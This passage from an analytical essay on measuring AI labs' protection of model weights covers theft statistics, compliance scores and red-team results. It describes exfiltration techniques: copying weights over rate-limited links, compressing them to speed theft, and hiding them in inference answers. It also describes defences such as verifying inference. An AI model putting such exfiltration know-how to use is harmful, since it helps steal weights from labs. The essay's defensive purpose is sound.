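Littlewood's group in London and researchers at Chalmers University in Gothenburg then tried to collect data. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes another, in which the researchers invited undergraduates to attack a network of computers and continuously recorded what they did.

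*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses experiments like these to divide an attack into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers know too little to have much chance of success. In the standard phase, they use established methods, and breaches are considerably more likely. In the innovative phase, they have to devise their own methods, and the chance of success drops again.

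The times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution, as the times between failures of many machines do. This means the chance of a breach in the next hour of work doesn't depend on how long the attacker has been trying. If breaches take ten hours on average, the chance is about 10% in the first hour and still about 10% in the fiftieth. Jonsson and Olovsson concluded that the standard methods of reliability engineering might work for security.

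This is encouraging for systems weak enough for students to break into. A frontier lab should already be able to stop most established methods, so a state attacker would spend much of its effort in the innovative phase, where the students had few successes. Littlewood and colleagues had anticipated this problem and advised researchers to start with systems that needed only modest security, because only those would be breached often enough to study. Attempts to demonstrate very high reliability in safety-critical software had been notably unsuccessful for the same reason.

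Hannes Holm's *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (2014) used real intrusions instead of students, analysing every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. Distributions with longer tails fitted the data better than the exponential distribution, which means that many computers were compromised quickly while others lasted far longer than a constant rate would predict. The time to the next intrusion also tended to get shorter as a computer suffered more intrusions.

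An average time to compromise is therefore a poor guide to any particular computer. The same probably applies to companies, since one careless lab could account for most of an industry's thefts. Holm's data also cover only detected intrusions, mostly on ordinary machines, and an intruder who gets into one machine usually has much more to do before they can steal a terabyte of weights. Red-team tests can provide data on a particular lab, but they have problems too.

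### What a record without thefts shows

The most direct evidence would be a count of past thefts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

Any count of weight thefts depends on what qualifies as theft. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND cited involved people who had received the weights legitimately. Meta had given its model to approved researchers, and someone posted it online. Mistral said that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of its model. Neither leak involved a break-in, but both companies lost control of their weights, which is the outcome a no-theft percentage is supposed to cover.

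Suppose there are five leading labs with five years of history each, which makes 25 company-years, and none of them has lost its weights. The natural temptation is to conclude that the risk is close to zero. But if each lab had an 11% chance of theft each year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no thefts in 25 company-years:

(1 − 0.113)^25 ≈ 0.05

A record of 25 company-years without a theft is consistent with an annual risk of up to about 11% per company, at 95% confidence. It is evidence against much higher risks, because at 20% a year the chance of no thefts would be less than one in 250. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 company-years without a theft, or sixty years for five labs. If two leaks like those at Meta and Mistral had occurred in the 25 company-years and counted as thefts, the best estimate would be 8% a year and the upper limit about 23%.

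This calculation also assumes that thefts become public. A lab can easily miss a theft because the owner of stolen information usually still has it, as Littlewood and colleagues remarked. A lab that notices may keep quiet, and so may an intelligence agency that learns of the theft. If only half of thefts become public, the upper limit doubles to about 23% a year. If a quarter do, it is about 45%. Given what RAND's experts reported about secret state attacks, the share could be even lower than a quarter.

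The 25 company-years aren't alike, either. A model from 2021 was a much less attractive target than one from 2026, and hackers in 2021 didn't have AI that could write exploits, so five years without a known theft are weak evidence about the next five.

Other parts of computer security also lack data on outcomes. *Counting the costs*, a report by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, recounts how government auditors criticised the 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy for having no measures of its results. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US policy, replied that "such measures do not currently exist in the cybersecurity field in general". The office's plan for carrying out the strategy tracked whether agencies had enacted each policy and had a budget for it, which doesn't show whether fewer attacks succeeded.

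The Atlantic Council attributes the poor data on harm from cyberattacks to silent failures, indirect costs that are hard to count and victims who don't report attacks. It recommends that existing reporting rules require consistent, updated figures for the harm from each incident, and that one federal body collect and publish them, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for unemployment. This would help insurers price coverage for ordinary cybercrime, which is common enough for statistics. It would help much less with model weights, because there are only a few frontier labs and hopefully there will be too few thefts for a good estimate, even with perfect reporting.

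### Estimating anyway

Douglas Hubbard and Richard Seiersen argue in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that a lack of data is no reason to avoid probabilities. They count anything that reduces uncertainty as a measurement, so an estimate can be useful without being precise. A security chief who must choose between two purchases is already guessing which one will prevent more harm. Writing the guess down as a probability lets others challenge it and helps the chief learn from mistakes.

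The best-known method for doing this is Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR. It breaks a risk down into quantities that are easier to estimate:

- how often an attacker acts against the asset
- the chance that the attacker's capability exceeds the strength of the defences
- how much a successful attack would cost

Multiplying the first two quantities gives the expected number of successful attacks a year. Estimators give a range for each quantity, and a computer draws thousands of random values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible results.

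Suppose Larkfield's staff expect between one serious attempt every two years and four attempts a year, and give each attempt a 1–10% chance of success. The chance of theft in a year then ranges from 0.5% to 33%. Most of the simulated results would fall well inside those limits, and the middle would be about 4%. If Larkfield published only the 4%, readers would overestimate how much its staff know.

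FAIR needs ranges from people who are calibrated, meaning that events to which they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Most people start out overconfident. When they give ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right answer to a trivia question, the ranges miss far more than one time in ten. Hubbard and Seiersen recommend training with such questions, because people improve when they see how often they were wrong.

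It is much less clear whether this skill carries over to predicting the theft of model weights. Answers to trivia questions can be checked, but a lab may never learn that its weights were stolen. Forecasts of rare events are also hard to test. Over a hundred company-years, a forecaster who puts the risk at 2% a year expects two thefts, and one who puts it at 5% expects five. If three were discovered, either forecaster could plausibly be right.

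*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) made a broader case against the numbers. It surveyed attempts to quantify security from 1981 to 2008, sorting them by what they tried to measure, what they assumed and how they tested their results. It found that the validity of most methods was "still strikingly unclear". Researchers had borrowed techniques from economics and reliability theory, along with assumptions that had little empirical support in security, and had rarely compared their models with real data or with one another.

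In *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?*, a blog post about the survey, Adam Shostack replied that Verendel had used the wrong standard. Nobody can correctly represent "health" as a number, but doctors usefully measure many aspects of it. Shostack thought quantification could be worthwhile if it made the confidentiality of information "less bad", even if the numbers weren't correct.

This is a good defence of narrow measures, such as a patient's temperature, but a weaker defence of a single score, such as rating the patient's overall health at 90%. Russell, a reader, pointed out under Shostack's post that Verendel's survey was about quantifying security as a whole, not narrower measures, and that it expressly did not reject the idea of quantification. Russell had also asked researchers why they didn't test their models. Some said they had to use methods their colleagues already accepted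 or simplify until the mathematics worked, and others left the testing to someone else. People in industry said testing academic theories was a waste of their time. The shortage of evidence therefore comes partly from how researchers work, and better experiments could reduce it.

Herley's argument about claims that no observation can refute often helps sceptics, but it counts at least as strongly against the main alternative to probabilities, a list of controls that advisers call necessary. The list only grows, because a new attack can add a control but years without a breach can't show that one is unnecessary. Herley's example is the advice to use a different strong password for every account. To follow it, a user with a hundred accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is as hard as memorising the first 1,362 places of pi.

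Vague conditions make such claims even harder to refute. No test can disprove a warning about what "a sufficiently motivated attacker" would do, because whoever made it can always say that the tester wasn't motivated enough. A probability for a specified attacker, budget and period is easier to check, at least over many forecasts.

Herley accepts that analysts lack probabilities for many attacks, but notes that people who rely on irrefutable claims also have to judge subjectively which ones are plausible, only without writing down the numbers. Attackers adapt, which makes past frequencies unreliable, but switching methods takes time and money. Herley thinks probabilities are very useful in practice when analysts take this into account. His argument is more convincing when the attackers are criminals than when they are an intelligence service with orders to get one particular set of weights.

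The estimators have the better argument when a lab is comparing its own options. If Larkfield's ten vectors are independent, closing one would reduce the annual chance of theft from 18.3% to 16.6%, while halving the attacker's chance on all ten would reduce it to 9.6%. The second option could be the better buy even if the true starting figure were twice as high. Verendel's criticism is harder to answer when a lab publishes the 18.3% as a fact about its security, since nobody has shown that such figures match how often weights are actually stolen.

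### How fast a terabyte can leave

A lab can directly measure one part of the problem, the time an attacker needs to copy the weights. An attacker who can send only 10 megabits a second out of the building needs a little over nine days to copy a one-terabyte model (eight trillion bits). A lab can enforce such a limit in its network equipment and test it by timing the transfer of a large file of random data. Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing data in May 2025 as part of its ASL-3 protections.

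The limit has to apply to all connections combined. If an attacker controls 10,000 servers and each can send 10 megabits a second, each server has to send only a ten-thousandth of the weights, and the attacker has the whole model in 80 seconds.

The delay helps only if somebody notices the theft in time. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, put this into a simple formula:

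chance of success = (1 − p)^T

If a lab has a chance p of detecting a thief on any given day, and copying the weights takes T days, the thief has a (1 − p)^T chance of finishing undetected. If p is 5% and the copying takes nine days, that chance is about 63%. The copying time is easy to measure, but p is an estimate, and the formula assumes that p stays the same from day to day.

Thieves can also shrink the file. Labs compress models to make them cheaper to run, but those models have to work immediately. A thief can compress the model further and repair the damage later with more training. Brown and colleagues compressed a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, about sixteenfold. They repaired it using about 0.01% as much data as the original training, and its accuracy on a broad test of knowledge was then only 1.6% lower than before compression. At that ratio, the nine-day theft takes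 14 hours, and the thief's chance of finishing rises to 97%.

The evidence for large models is weaker. Brown and colleagues also compressed a model with seven billion parameters to about a tenth of its size. After a much shorter repair, it scored 48.5% on the same test, compared with the 70% or so its developer had reported for the original. They suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, based on how closely the compressed numbers matched the original ones, but they didn't show that a model compressed that far still worked. A lab would be unwise to assume a theft would take the full nine days, but it doesn't yet have good reason to plan for one that takes an hour and a half.

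A lab with many customers can't easily cut its outgoing data to 10 megabits a second, because it has to send them answers. An intruder who controls the servers can hide pieces of the weights inside those answers and collect them through fake customer accounts. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the answers by rerunning the model on a separate, trusted computer. A model chooses each word partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model and seed, the trusted computer should choose nearly the same words, so an answer that carries hidden data will differ from the trusted computer's version.

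Small differences between chips cause some honest mismatches, so the thief can still hide a little data among them. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model at a lab that sends out a terabyte a day, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of one. By then the lab might have a better model, which would make the stolen one worth less.

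Compression would undo part of this gain. If the thief could shrink the weights sixteenfold, the delay would fall from 200 days to 12 or 13, and a hundredfold reduction would cut it to two. A lab that reports the delay should therefore state both the speed limit and the file size it assumed.

These delays don't apply to an employee who walks out with the weights on a disk. Brown and colleagues exclude physical insiders from their threat model and assume that the attacker has already reached the unencrypted weights. Larkfield could truthfully report that copying its weights over the network takes nine days and still lose them in an afternoon to the engineer who doesn't need a second person's approval.

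## Checklists and maturity models

Larkfield's chief executive arrived at 90% by counting controls, and most official security scores also start from a count. The result depends on which items are on the list and how much weight each one carries.

### Scoring a defence contractor

The US Defense Department scores its contractors this way. Contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements in 14 families, such as access control and physical protection. The department checks them through its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, and level 2 covers all 110 requirements.

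Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each unmet requirement. The deduction is larger for gaps that could do more harm.

| Possible effect of the gap | Points lost | Requirements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant exploitation of the network, or theft of the protected information | 5 | 44 | 220 |
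| A specific and confined effect | 3 | 14 | 42 |
| A limited or indirect effect | 1 | 51 | 51 |

A contractor that met none of these 109 requirements would lose 313 points and score −203. The remaining requirement, a written security plan, has no point value because assessors can't complete an assessment without one. Two of the five-point requirements allow partial credit. For example, a contractor loses only three points if it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) for remote and privileged users but not for everyone else.

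Suppose Larkfield meets every requirement except the one to find and fix software flaws promptly, which is worth five points. It scores 105. *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a summary by the department's chief information officer, gives the minimum passing score as 88, which is 80% of 110. Larkfield still fails, because under the eCFR a contractor with gaps can pass only conditionally, and each gap must normally be worth only one point. The conditional pass expires after 180 days unless the contractor closes the gaps. A company with 22 one-point gaps scores 88 and can pass conditionally, but Larkfield can't, even though it has only one gap and scores 17 points higher.

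This rule is sensible because it stops a contractor from making up for a serious gap with many minor controls. But it also means that the department doesn't decide who passes by score alone. A company with 88 points can pass while one with 105 fails, and someone who knew only the scores would probably guess the opposite.

The 80% depends on where the scale puts zero, which is arbitrary, as it is with degrees Celsius. A score of 88 is 80% of the maximum, 110, but it is 93% of the way from the minimum, −203, to the maximum. The score also doesn't measure the share of requirements in place. A company that meets 88 of the 110 requirements could score anything from 0 to 88, depending on which 22 are missing.

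The points also reflect a judgement about protecting defence contractors' information, and they fit model weights badly. Separation of duties, which prevents one person from controlling every step of a sensitive task, is worth one point, while authorising wireless connections is worth five. Two-person approval isn't on the list, nor is it among the 24 extra requirements of CMMC's top level. Larkfield could fix its software flaws, score a perfect 110 and still have an engineer who can copy the weights single-handedly.

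Assessors can mark a requirement as "met" even if it isn't fully in place. They accept a temporary deficiency if the contractor has a plan and is making progress on it, and a permanent exception if the security plan describes it. They also look only at systems within the assessment's scope, which excludes computers that can't handle the protected information and that the contractor keeps separate from those that do. At level 2, they review only the paperwork for test equipment that the contractor can't fully secure. For an AI lab, whether to include researchers' laptops could matter more than any of the deductions.

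Contractors do much of the scoring themselves. The department's final rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Federal Register, 2024), acknowledged that the department had relied on contractors' own statements and verified only some of them. Outside assessors were due to take a much larger role in November 2026, but in July the department announced in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) that it was suspending that phase and keeping the self-assessments. According to the National Law Review, officials were concerned that certification had raised costs without proportionate operational benefits.

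The department then asked contractors for their views and received more than 1,100 responses. Over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The responses are good evidence that certification is expensive but weak evidence about whether it works, since the respondents are the companies that would have to pay for it. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, also wanted the programme to depend less on assessments at a single point in time. By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

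For now, a score of 110 may be based only on a company's self-assessment. Reporting it carries some risk for the company, because a senior official has to affirm the score every year and government assessors can investigate and overrule it.

### Levels of maturity

A maturity model grades how well established an organisation's security practices are, usually on a scale that starts at ad hoc. The US Energy Department's Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2), designed for energy companies, covers ten domains, such as risk management and access control, and gives each one a level from 0 to 3. An organisation earns a level in a domain only if it performs every practice at that level and those below, as Industrial Cyber explains in *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model*.

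Suppose Larkfield performs every practice in nine domains, but in the tenth, access, it skips the basic practice of closing the accounts of people who leave. C2M2 would put it at level 3 in nine domains and level 0 in access. The average is 2.7 out of 3, or 90%, and somebody who saw only the average would not know that former employees could still log in.

Some official schemes do use averages. The inspectors general who audit US federal agencies rate them from 1 (ad hoc) to 5 (optimised) on a long list of measures, and since 2023 their guidance has been to work from the averages. An average at least rises when an agency improves. Under C2M2's rule, Larkfield would be at level 0 in access whether it skipped one basic practice or all of them, so a year of improvements might not change its level.

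C2M2's levels are also less strict than they sound, because a practice counts as performed if it is only "largely implemented". The organisation makes that judgement itself, typically in a one-day workshop, according to the Energy Department's *C2M2 Self-Evaluation Guide*. The workshop helps managers find neglected areas quickly, but it isn't designed to convince a sceptical outsider.

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a widely used guide to managing security risk, has four tiers: Partial, Risk Informed, Repeatable and Adaptive. They describe how rigorously an organisation governs and manages its risks. At Tier 1 it deals with risks case by case, and at Tier 4 it keeps adjusting its practices as threats change. People often mistake the tiers for security levels. NIST said in the 2018 version that they were not maturity levels either, and it encourages organisations to move up only when the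 risks, the rules they must follow or the costs and benefits justify it.

A Tier 4 lab could still be easy for a foreign intelligence service to steal from. Its managers might study the threat every month, calculate what it would cost to stop such a service, and knowingly accept the risk because they can't afford the defenses. That would be excellent risk management for the company, but the public might not want to accept the same risk.

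### A checklist for SL5

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into a checklist of requirements for AI labs. It selects controls from NIST SP 800-53, the US government's main catalogue of security controls, and adds instructions for labs. The first version has 43 controls in ten families.

| Family | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | A hardware limit on how fast data can leave |
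| Supply chain | 9 | Physical inspection of critical hardware |
| Acquisition | 5 | Contracts for chips with built-in security features |
| System and information integrity | 5 | Chips that run only signed code |
| Access control | 4 | Two-person approval for operations on the weights |
| Physical protection | 3 | Interlocking doors at every entrance |
| Personnel security | 3 | Repeated background checks |
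| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software near the weights |
| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity before receiving data |
| Programme management | 1 | A team that deals with insider threats |

Together they describe a company very different from today's labs. The weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single building. A larger research network surrounds these and also has no connection to the outside world. All of it is in windowless rooms shielded against electromagnetic leaks, and nobody may be in them alone.

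The list is far from a complete test of SL5. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and custom chips, because a lab that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on them now. The complete version will build on the US rules for cloud systems that hold secret information. Those rules incorporate FedRAMP High, a set of 410 controls, so the current 43 items are probably at most about a tenth of the complete list.

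Even if a lab had all 43 controls, they might not work. One control requires labs to screen incoming data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate their models, but the standard says the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the kind SL5 is meant to stop. It also says that private companies are limited in how well they can vet their staff and may need the government's help. It is unclear whether suitable chips will be available in time.

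The standard leaves many important values for each lab to choose, including the speed limit on data leaving a Weight Enclave. The limit is supposed to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", and the lab decides what is acceptable. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take nine days at 10 megabits a second, but just over two hours at a gigabit a second. Two labs could both report that they have this control even if theft would take a hundred times longer at one than at the other.

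Suppose Larkfield announces that it has 70% of the SL5 controls (30 of 43). It might lack all nine supply-chain controls and four of the five on acquisition. Ten of those thirteen consist mostly of instructions to follow an existing NIST guide. Larkfield would be vulnerable to tampered hardware, which is a serious problem if the attacker is a leading state but a much smaller one if it is a criminal gang.

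Or Larkfield might have those but lack all eleven controls on systems and communications, two-person approval, and the rule about approved software. The weights could then be on a network with an internet connection and no limit on outgoing data, and a gang might well be able to steal them. Larkfield would score 70% in both cases. That score doesn't mean Larkfield is 70% of the way to SL5, or at "SL3.5".

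The figure would be more useful for tracking progress. If Larkfield had 40% of the controls last year and has 70% now, it has probably spent money on construction and hardware, which are hard to fake and slow to reverse. A list of the thirteen missing controls would be even more useful, but Larkfield might reasonably keep it private because thieves could use it.

Somebody also has to confirm that the thirty controls exist. The standard relies on the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager to certify the secure rooms. Another of its open questions is whether this provides meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

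### Do high scorers suffer fewer breaches?

The most impressive figures in favour of checklists come from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that certifies organisations with five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on users' access and defences against malware. The UK government has reported that certified organisations make 92% fewer insurance claims than uncertified ones.

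This doesn't show that certification prevents 92% of claims, because careful companies are more likely to get certified. Suppose that each year 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim, whether or not they are certified. If 90% of certified companies are careful but only 20% of the others are, 1.9% of certified companies will claim, compared with 8.2% of the rest, so the certified companies' claim rate will be 77% lower even though the certificate has no effect.

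The scheme's own insurance complicates the comparison further. Small British organisations that certify their whole business can get cyber cover included, so some policyholders never went looking for insurance and may not think to claim. Still, only an extreme difference between the two groups would explain the whole 92%, and there are direct reasons to expect the scheme to have some effect. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University assessed it against 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with readily available tools, and found that its controls would mitigate most of them.

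In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with their later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, for example by switching off unnecessary features, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Companies that used multi-factor authentication on all remote logins, administrator accounts and critical data were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. CMMC's partial credit for multi-factor authentication that covers only some users may therefore be too generous.

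These are correlations too, and a company that hardens its systems probably does many other things well. But they are more useful than a total score because they suggest which items deserve the most points. Nobody has produced comparable evidence that a five-point gap under CMMC is five times as harmful as a one-point gap.

Checklist answers may be wrong. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication to protect its servers, but according to Travelers, only its firewall was protected this way. Insurance applicants have an obvious reason to give reassuring answers, and so does a lab that fills in a checklist for its regulator.

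The best-known failures of security checklists involve payment cards. Companies that handle card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), and the larger ones need a formal assessment. Heartland Payment Systems, a card processor, passed one in April 2008. In January 2009 it disclosed a breach that had exposed about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013, and within three months thieves had used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get in and take the details of 40 million cards.

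After Heartland was breached, Visa responded that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. Visa had a point, because a certificate can easily go out of date. Verizon, which carries out PCI assessments, reported in 2015 that fewer than a third of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing. But an investigator who goes through a long checklist after a breach will nearly always find something missing. If that is enough to declare the company non-compliant, no breach can count against the checklist. This is Herley's objection to security claims that nothing can refute. A fairer test would compare breach rates among companies that had passed and companies that hadn't, using their status before anyone knew which had been breached.

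The Heartland and Target cases show that passing an assessment doesn't make a company safe, but two cases are too few to show whether companies that pass are breached less often than those that fail. Given these cases and the insurance figures, basic controls probably reduce losses from ordinary crime, though nobody has measured well by how much.

There is much less reason to apply that conclusion to espionage. A basic checklist may help largely by sending criminals to easier targets, which doesn't work on an intelligence service that wants Larkfield's weights in particular.

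Insurance data would rarely include the theft of a model's weights. Ransomware victims file claims because their computers have stopped working, but a lab may never notice that someone has copied its weights. The 92% figure would therefore be much the same even if spies stole from certified and uncertified companies equally often.

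## Success rates in red-team tests

Larkfield can complete every item on a checklist without learning whether its controls would stop an attacker. To find out, it has to let somebody attack them. Its red team made 50 attempts, and 41 failed. The company could therefore call itself 82% secure, but that figure can depend as much on the team's instructions as on the defences.

### From the rules to the report

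Bank regulators have published some of the most detailed instructions for red teams, such as the European Central Bank's TIBER-EU framework and the Bank of England's CBEST. An ordinary penetration test looks for technical flaws, often in a single system. In a red-team exercise, according to the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the testers imitate a real attacker and target an organisation's people and procedures as well as its computers.

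A red-team test starts with rules of engagement, which set the targets, the permitted methods and the conditions for stopping. Under the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*, the regulator and the bank agree on what the testers should try to do to each important system, such as steal its data or shut it down. The testers need legal permission, because breaking into a computer without it is a crime. A small control group at the bank knows about the test and can halt it if it might damage a live system.

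The testers then research the organisation, get in, move towards their targets, called flags, and try to get out with what they came for. An AI lab could use a dummy file stored beside the weights as a flag, so that nobody has to move the real weights. If the testers get stuck and have no time for another approach, the control group can give them a "leg-up", such as a password, so that they can still test the defences further in.

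The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) requires the testers' final report to list the flags they reached and missed, which methods worked and which failed, any leg-ups, and the repairs they recommend. The report should also state how skilled an attacker would have needed to be. In the ECB's example, the testers imitate a state attacker, but an intermediate hacker with existing tools could have done the same. A lab's managers would learn more from that remark than from a success rate.

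### What changes the rate

The definition of success makes an obvious difference. Larkfield's 82% counts an attempt as successful if the testers got into any company account. The same 50 attempts could produce several other figures:

| What counts as success | Successful attempts | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into any account | 9 | 82% |
| Reaching the research network | 4 | 92% |
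| Reaching the server that holds the weights | 1 | 98% |
| Copying a dummy file from that server without setting off an alarm | 0 | 100% |

Where the testers start can affect the success rate even more. Most of Larkfield's testers started outside the company. If they had all started with the account of an engineer who can single-handedly copy the weights, most of the attempts might have succeeded. The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* recommends simulating malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers, because defences may be weaker inside a network than at its edge.

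Red teams also have much less time and money than the strongest attackers. CBEST allows about 14 weeks for the testing itself. Six testers would put in 84 person-weeks in that time, while the 100 people in one of RAND's OC4 operations put in 5,200 over a year, about sixty times as much. Leg-ups and inside information make up for part of the difference, since the testers can skip months of research. But if the testers need a leg-up to reach the weights, Larkfield has to decide whether that counts as a success, and it has a reason not to count it.

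Some methods are off limits to red teams. TIBER-EU allows ruses by phone and in person, and even sending people into the organisation under a pretext, where the law permits it. A legal test can't include blackmailing an engineer or threatening their family. A lab could stage a fake bribe, but it may not want its staff to wonder whether every approach is a test. If no one took a bribe during a test, that may be because no one was offered one.

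Whether the defenders know about the test also matters. Security staff who expect an attack will watch their alarms more closely than usual, so TIBER-EU keeps the test secret from them. The Bank of England lists warning them among the ways a firm might manipulate a test to look better, along with leaving vulnerable systems out of the scope, altering the final report and pressuring the testers. Testers who suspect any of this must tell the regulator. A red team that a lab hires on its own initiative may have nobody to tell except the lab.

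### What ten failures prove

Suppose Larkfield's red team makes ten comparable attempts to reach the weights, and all ten fail. The chance of success may still be well above zero. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of succeeding, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The highest value of *q* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

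For ten attempts, that is about 26%. The same calculation used years without a known theft to give an upper limit on the risk of theft.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest plausible chance of success per attempt (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If each attempt is a full 14-week campaign, a single team would need almost sixteen years to make 59 attempts. Larkfield could easily send out 299 fake login pages, but those would only measure how often one small step of a campaign works.

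The estimate isn't much more precise when some attempts succeed. With 41 failures in 50 attempts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, so Larkfield couldn't honestly claim to have improved if next year's figure were 86%.

Even an exact failure rate of 82% wouldn't mean an 82% chance of keeping an attacker out, because attackers can try again.

### Why fifty attempts may count as one

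These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real ones aren't. Suppose the testers send the same fake login page to fifty employees, and Larkfield's email filter blocks every message. The filter would probably have blocked either all of them or none, so the result is closer to one failed attempt than to fifty. If it is counted as one, the highest plausible success rate is 95%, compared with 6% after fifty independent failures.

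Attempts can also affect one another. An account that the testers take over on Monday can make five more attacks succeed on Tuesday. But the first clumsy attempt may alert the security staff, and the next ten may fail for that reason alone. A patient attacker would try to avoid alerting them.

The bigger problem is that the attempts aren't a random sample of future attacks. Nobody has a list of Larkfield's future attackers to sample from, the way a pollster can sample from a list of voters. Its testers are security professionals available for hire, and they mostly use methods they know. If all 300 of their attempts fail, the success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 1%. But if a tenth of real attacks use a method the testers never tried, and it always works, the real success rate is at least 10%. Another 3,000 attempts by the same testers wouldn't reveal that method.

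### Repaired flaws and unknown ones

Larkfield's nine break-ins relied on four flaws. The company repairs all four and asks the red team to repeat its 50 attempts. All 50 fail, so the score rises from 82% to 100%.

The repairs make Larkfield more secure, since an attacker can no longer use those flaws. But the second test covered only flaws the company already knew about. It repaired four flaws and would score 100% whether it had started with five or four hundred.

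A second red team would help, as long as it works separately and doesn't see the first team's list. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, including five that the first team also found. The first team therefore found a third of the flaws the second team found. If it also found a third of all the flaws, there are about 60. The two teams have found 30 different flaws between them, so about 30 are still unknown. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way.

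This estimate is probably too low, because both teams will tend to find the same easy flaws. It also leaves out any flaw that neither team had the skill to find. Still, an estimate of at least 30 remaining flaws is a better warning than a report that 100% of attacks failed.

### Thirty minutes with named tools

Safe makers have a better way to report test results. A safe earns a TL-30 rating from UL, an American testing organisation, if its testers cannot open the door, or cut a hole of a set size through it, within thirty minutes.

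Two people carry out the attack in a UL safe test, according to American Security Safes' *UL Rated Safes*. Dean Safe, a dealer, lists carbide drills, power saws and devices that apply pressure among the permitted tools. The clock runs only while a tool is working on the safe, so it stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit. Safe and Vault Store, another dealer, explains that the testers also have the manufacturer's blueprints and can take the safe apart before the test to see how it works.

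The name of each grade summarises its conditions. KL Security's *UL 687 Burglary Safe* gives the full list, which runs from TL-15, for fifteen minutes against tools, to TXTL-60X6, for sixty minutes against tools, torches and explosives. "X6" means the rating covers all six sides. A plain TL-30 rating covers only the door and front face, so a break-in through the back doesn't contradict it.

Even here, the unit can be confusing. KL Security describes TL-30 as a "30-man-minute test", which two testers would use up in fifteen minutes. The two dealers describe thirty minutes of working time, which would be twice as demanding with two testers.

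UL doesn't need a success rate, because its testers try to find the best attack and a single success fails the safe. This works because cutting through steel takes time even for someone who knows exactly how. Drills and saws improve slowly, and the next safe off the production line is almost identical to the one tested. A thief has to work next to the safe and start over on the next one. The owner can therefore compare thirty minutes with the time a guard takes to arrive.

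Almost none of this is true of software. A hacker might spend six months looking for a flaw and then need only seconds to use it on any computer that has it. The hacker can do most of that work on their own copy of the software, so a clock that ran only during the attack on Larkfield would not count it. A new zero-day can make a list of permitted tools obsolete overnight. Larkfield also updates its software constantly, so within weeks of a test it is running software the testers never saw.

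A lab can still state its conditions as clearly as UL does. Larkfield could report a test like this:

> From March to May 2026, six testers with $300,000 and a named AI model spent twelve weeks trying to reach our weights and did not succeed. They started with an ordinary employee's laptop and could not bribe or threaten anyone. Our security staff did not know about the test.

This is one failed attempt, so it can't support a percentage. But readers can see which attackers the test covered, how old it is, and that it didn't check whether an engineer would take a bribe. A second team could also repeat it.

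### How regulators test banks

CBEST, which regulators have used since 2014, produces roughly this kind of result. An indicative schedule allows about six weeks to set up the test, ten to gather intelligence, fourteen for the attack and four to agree on repairs, but projects take nine to twelve months on average.

The intelligence phase addresses part of the sampling problem. An independent company profiles the bank's likely attackers, supports each profile with evidence, and looks for information about the bank that those attackers could find. It then writes scenarios, which a testing company carries out on live systems. These tests still aren't a random sample of future attacks, but the testers imitate likely attackers instead of using their own favorite methods. For an AI lab, the intelligence company would have to judge which governments want the model and how they usually operate. Intelligence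 agencies probably know more about this than any company does.

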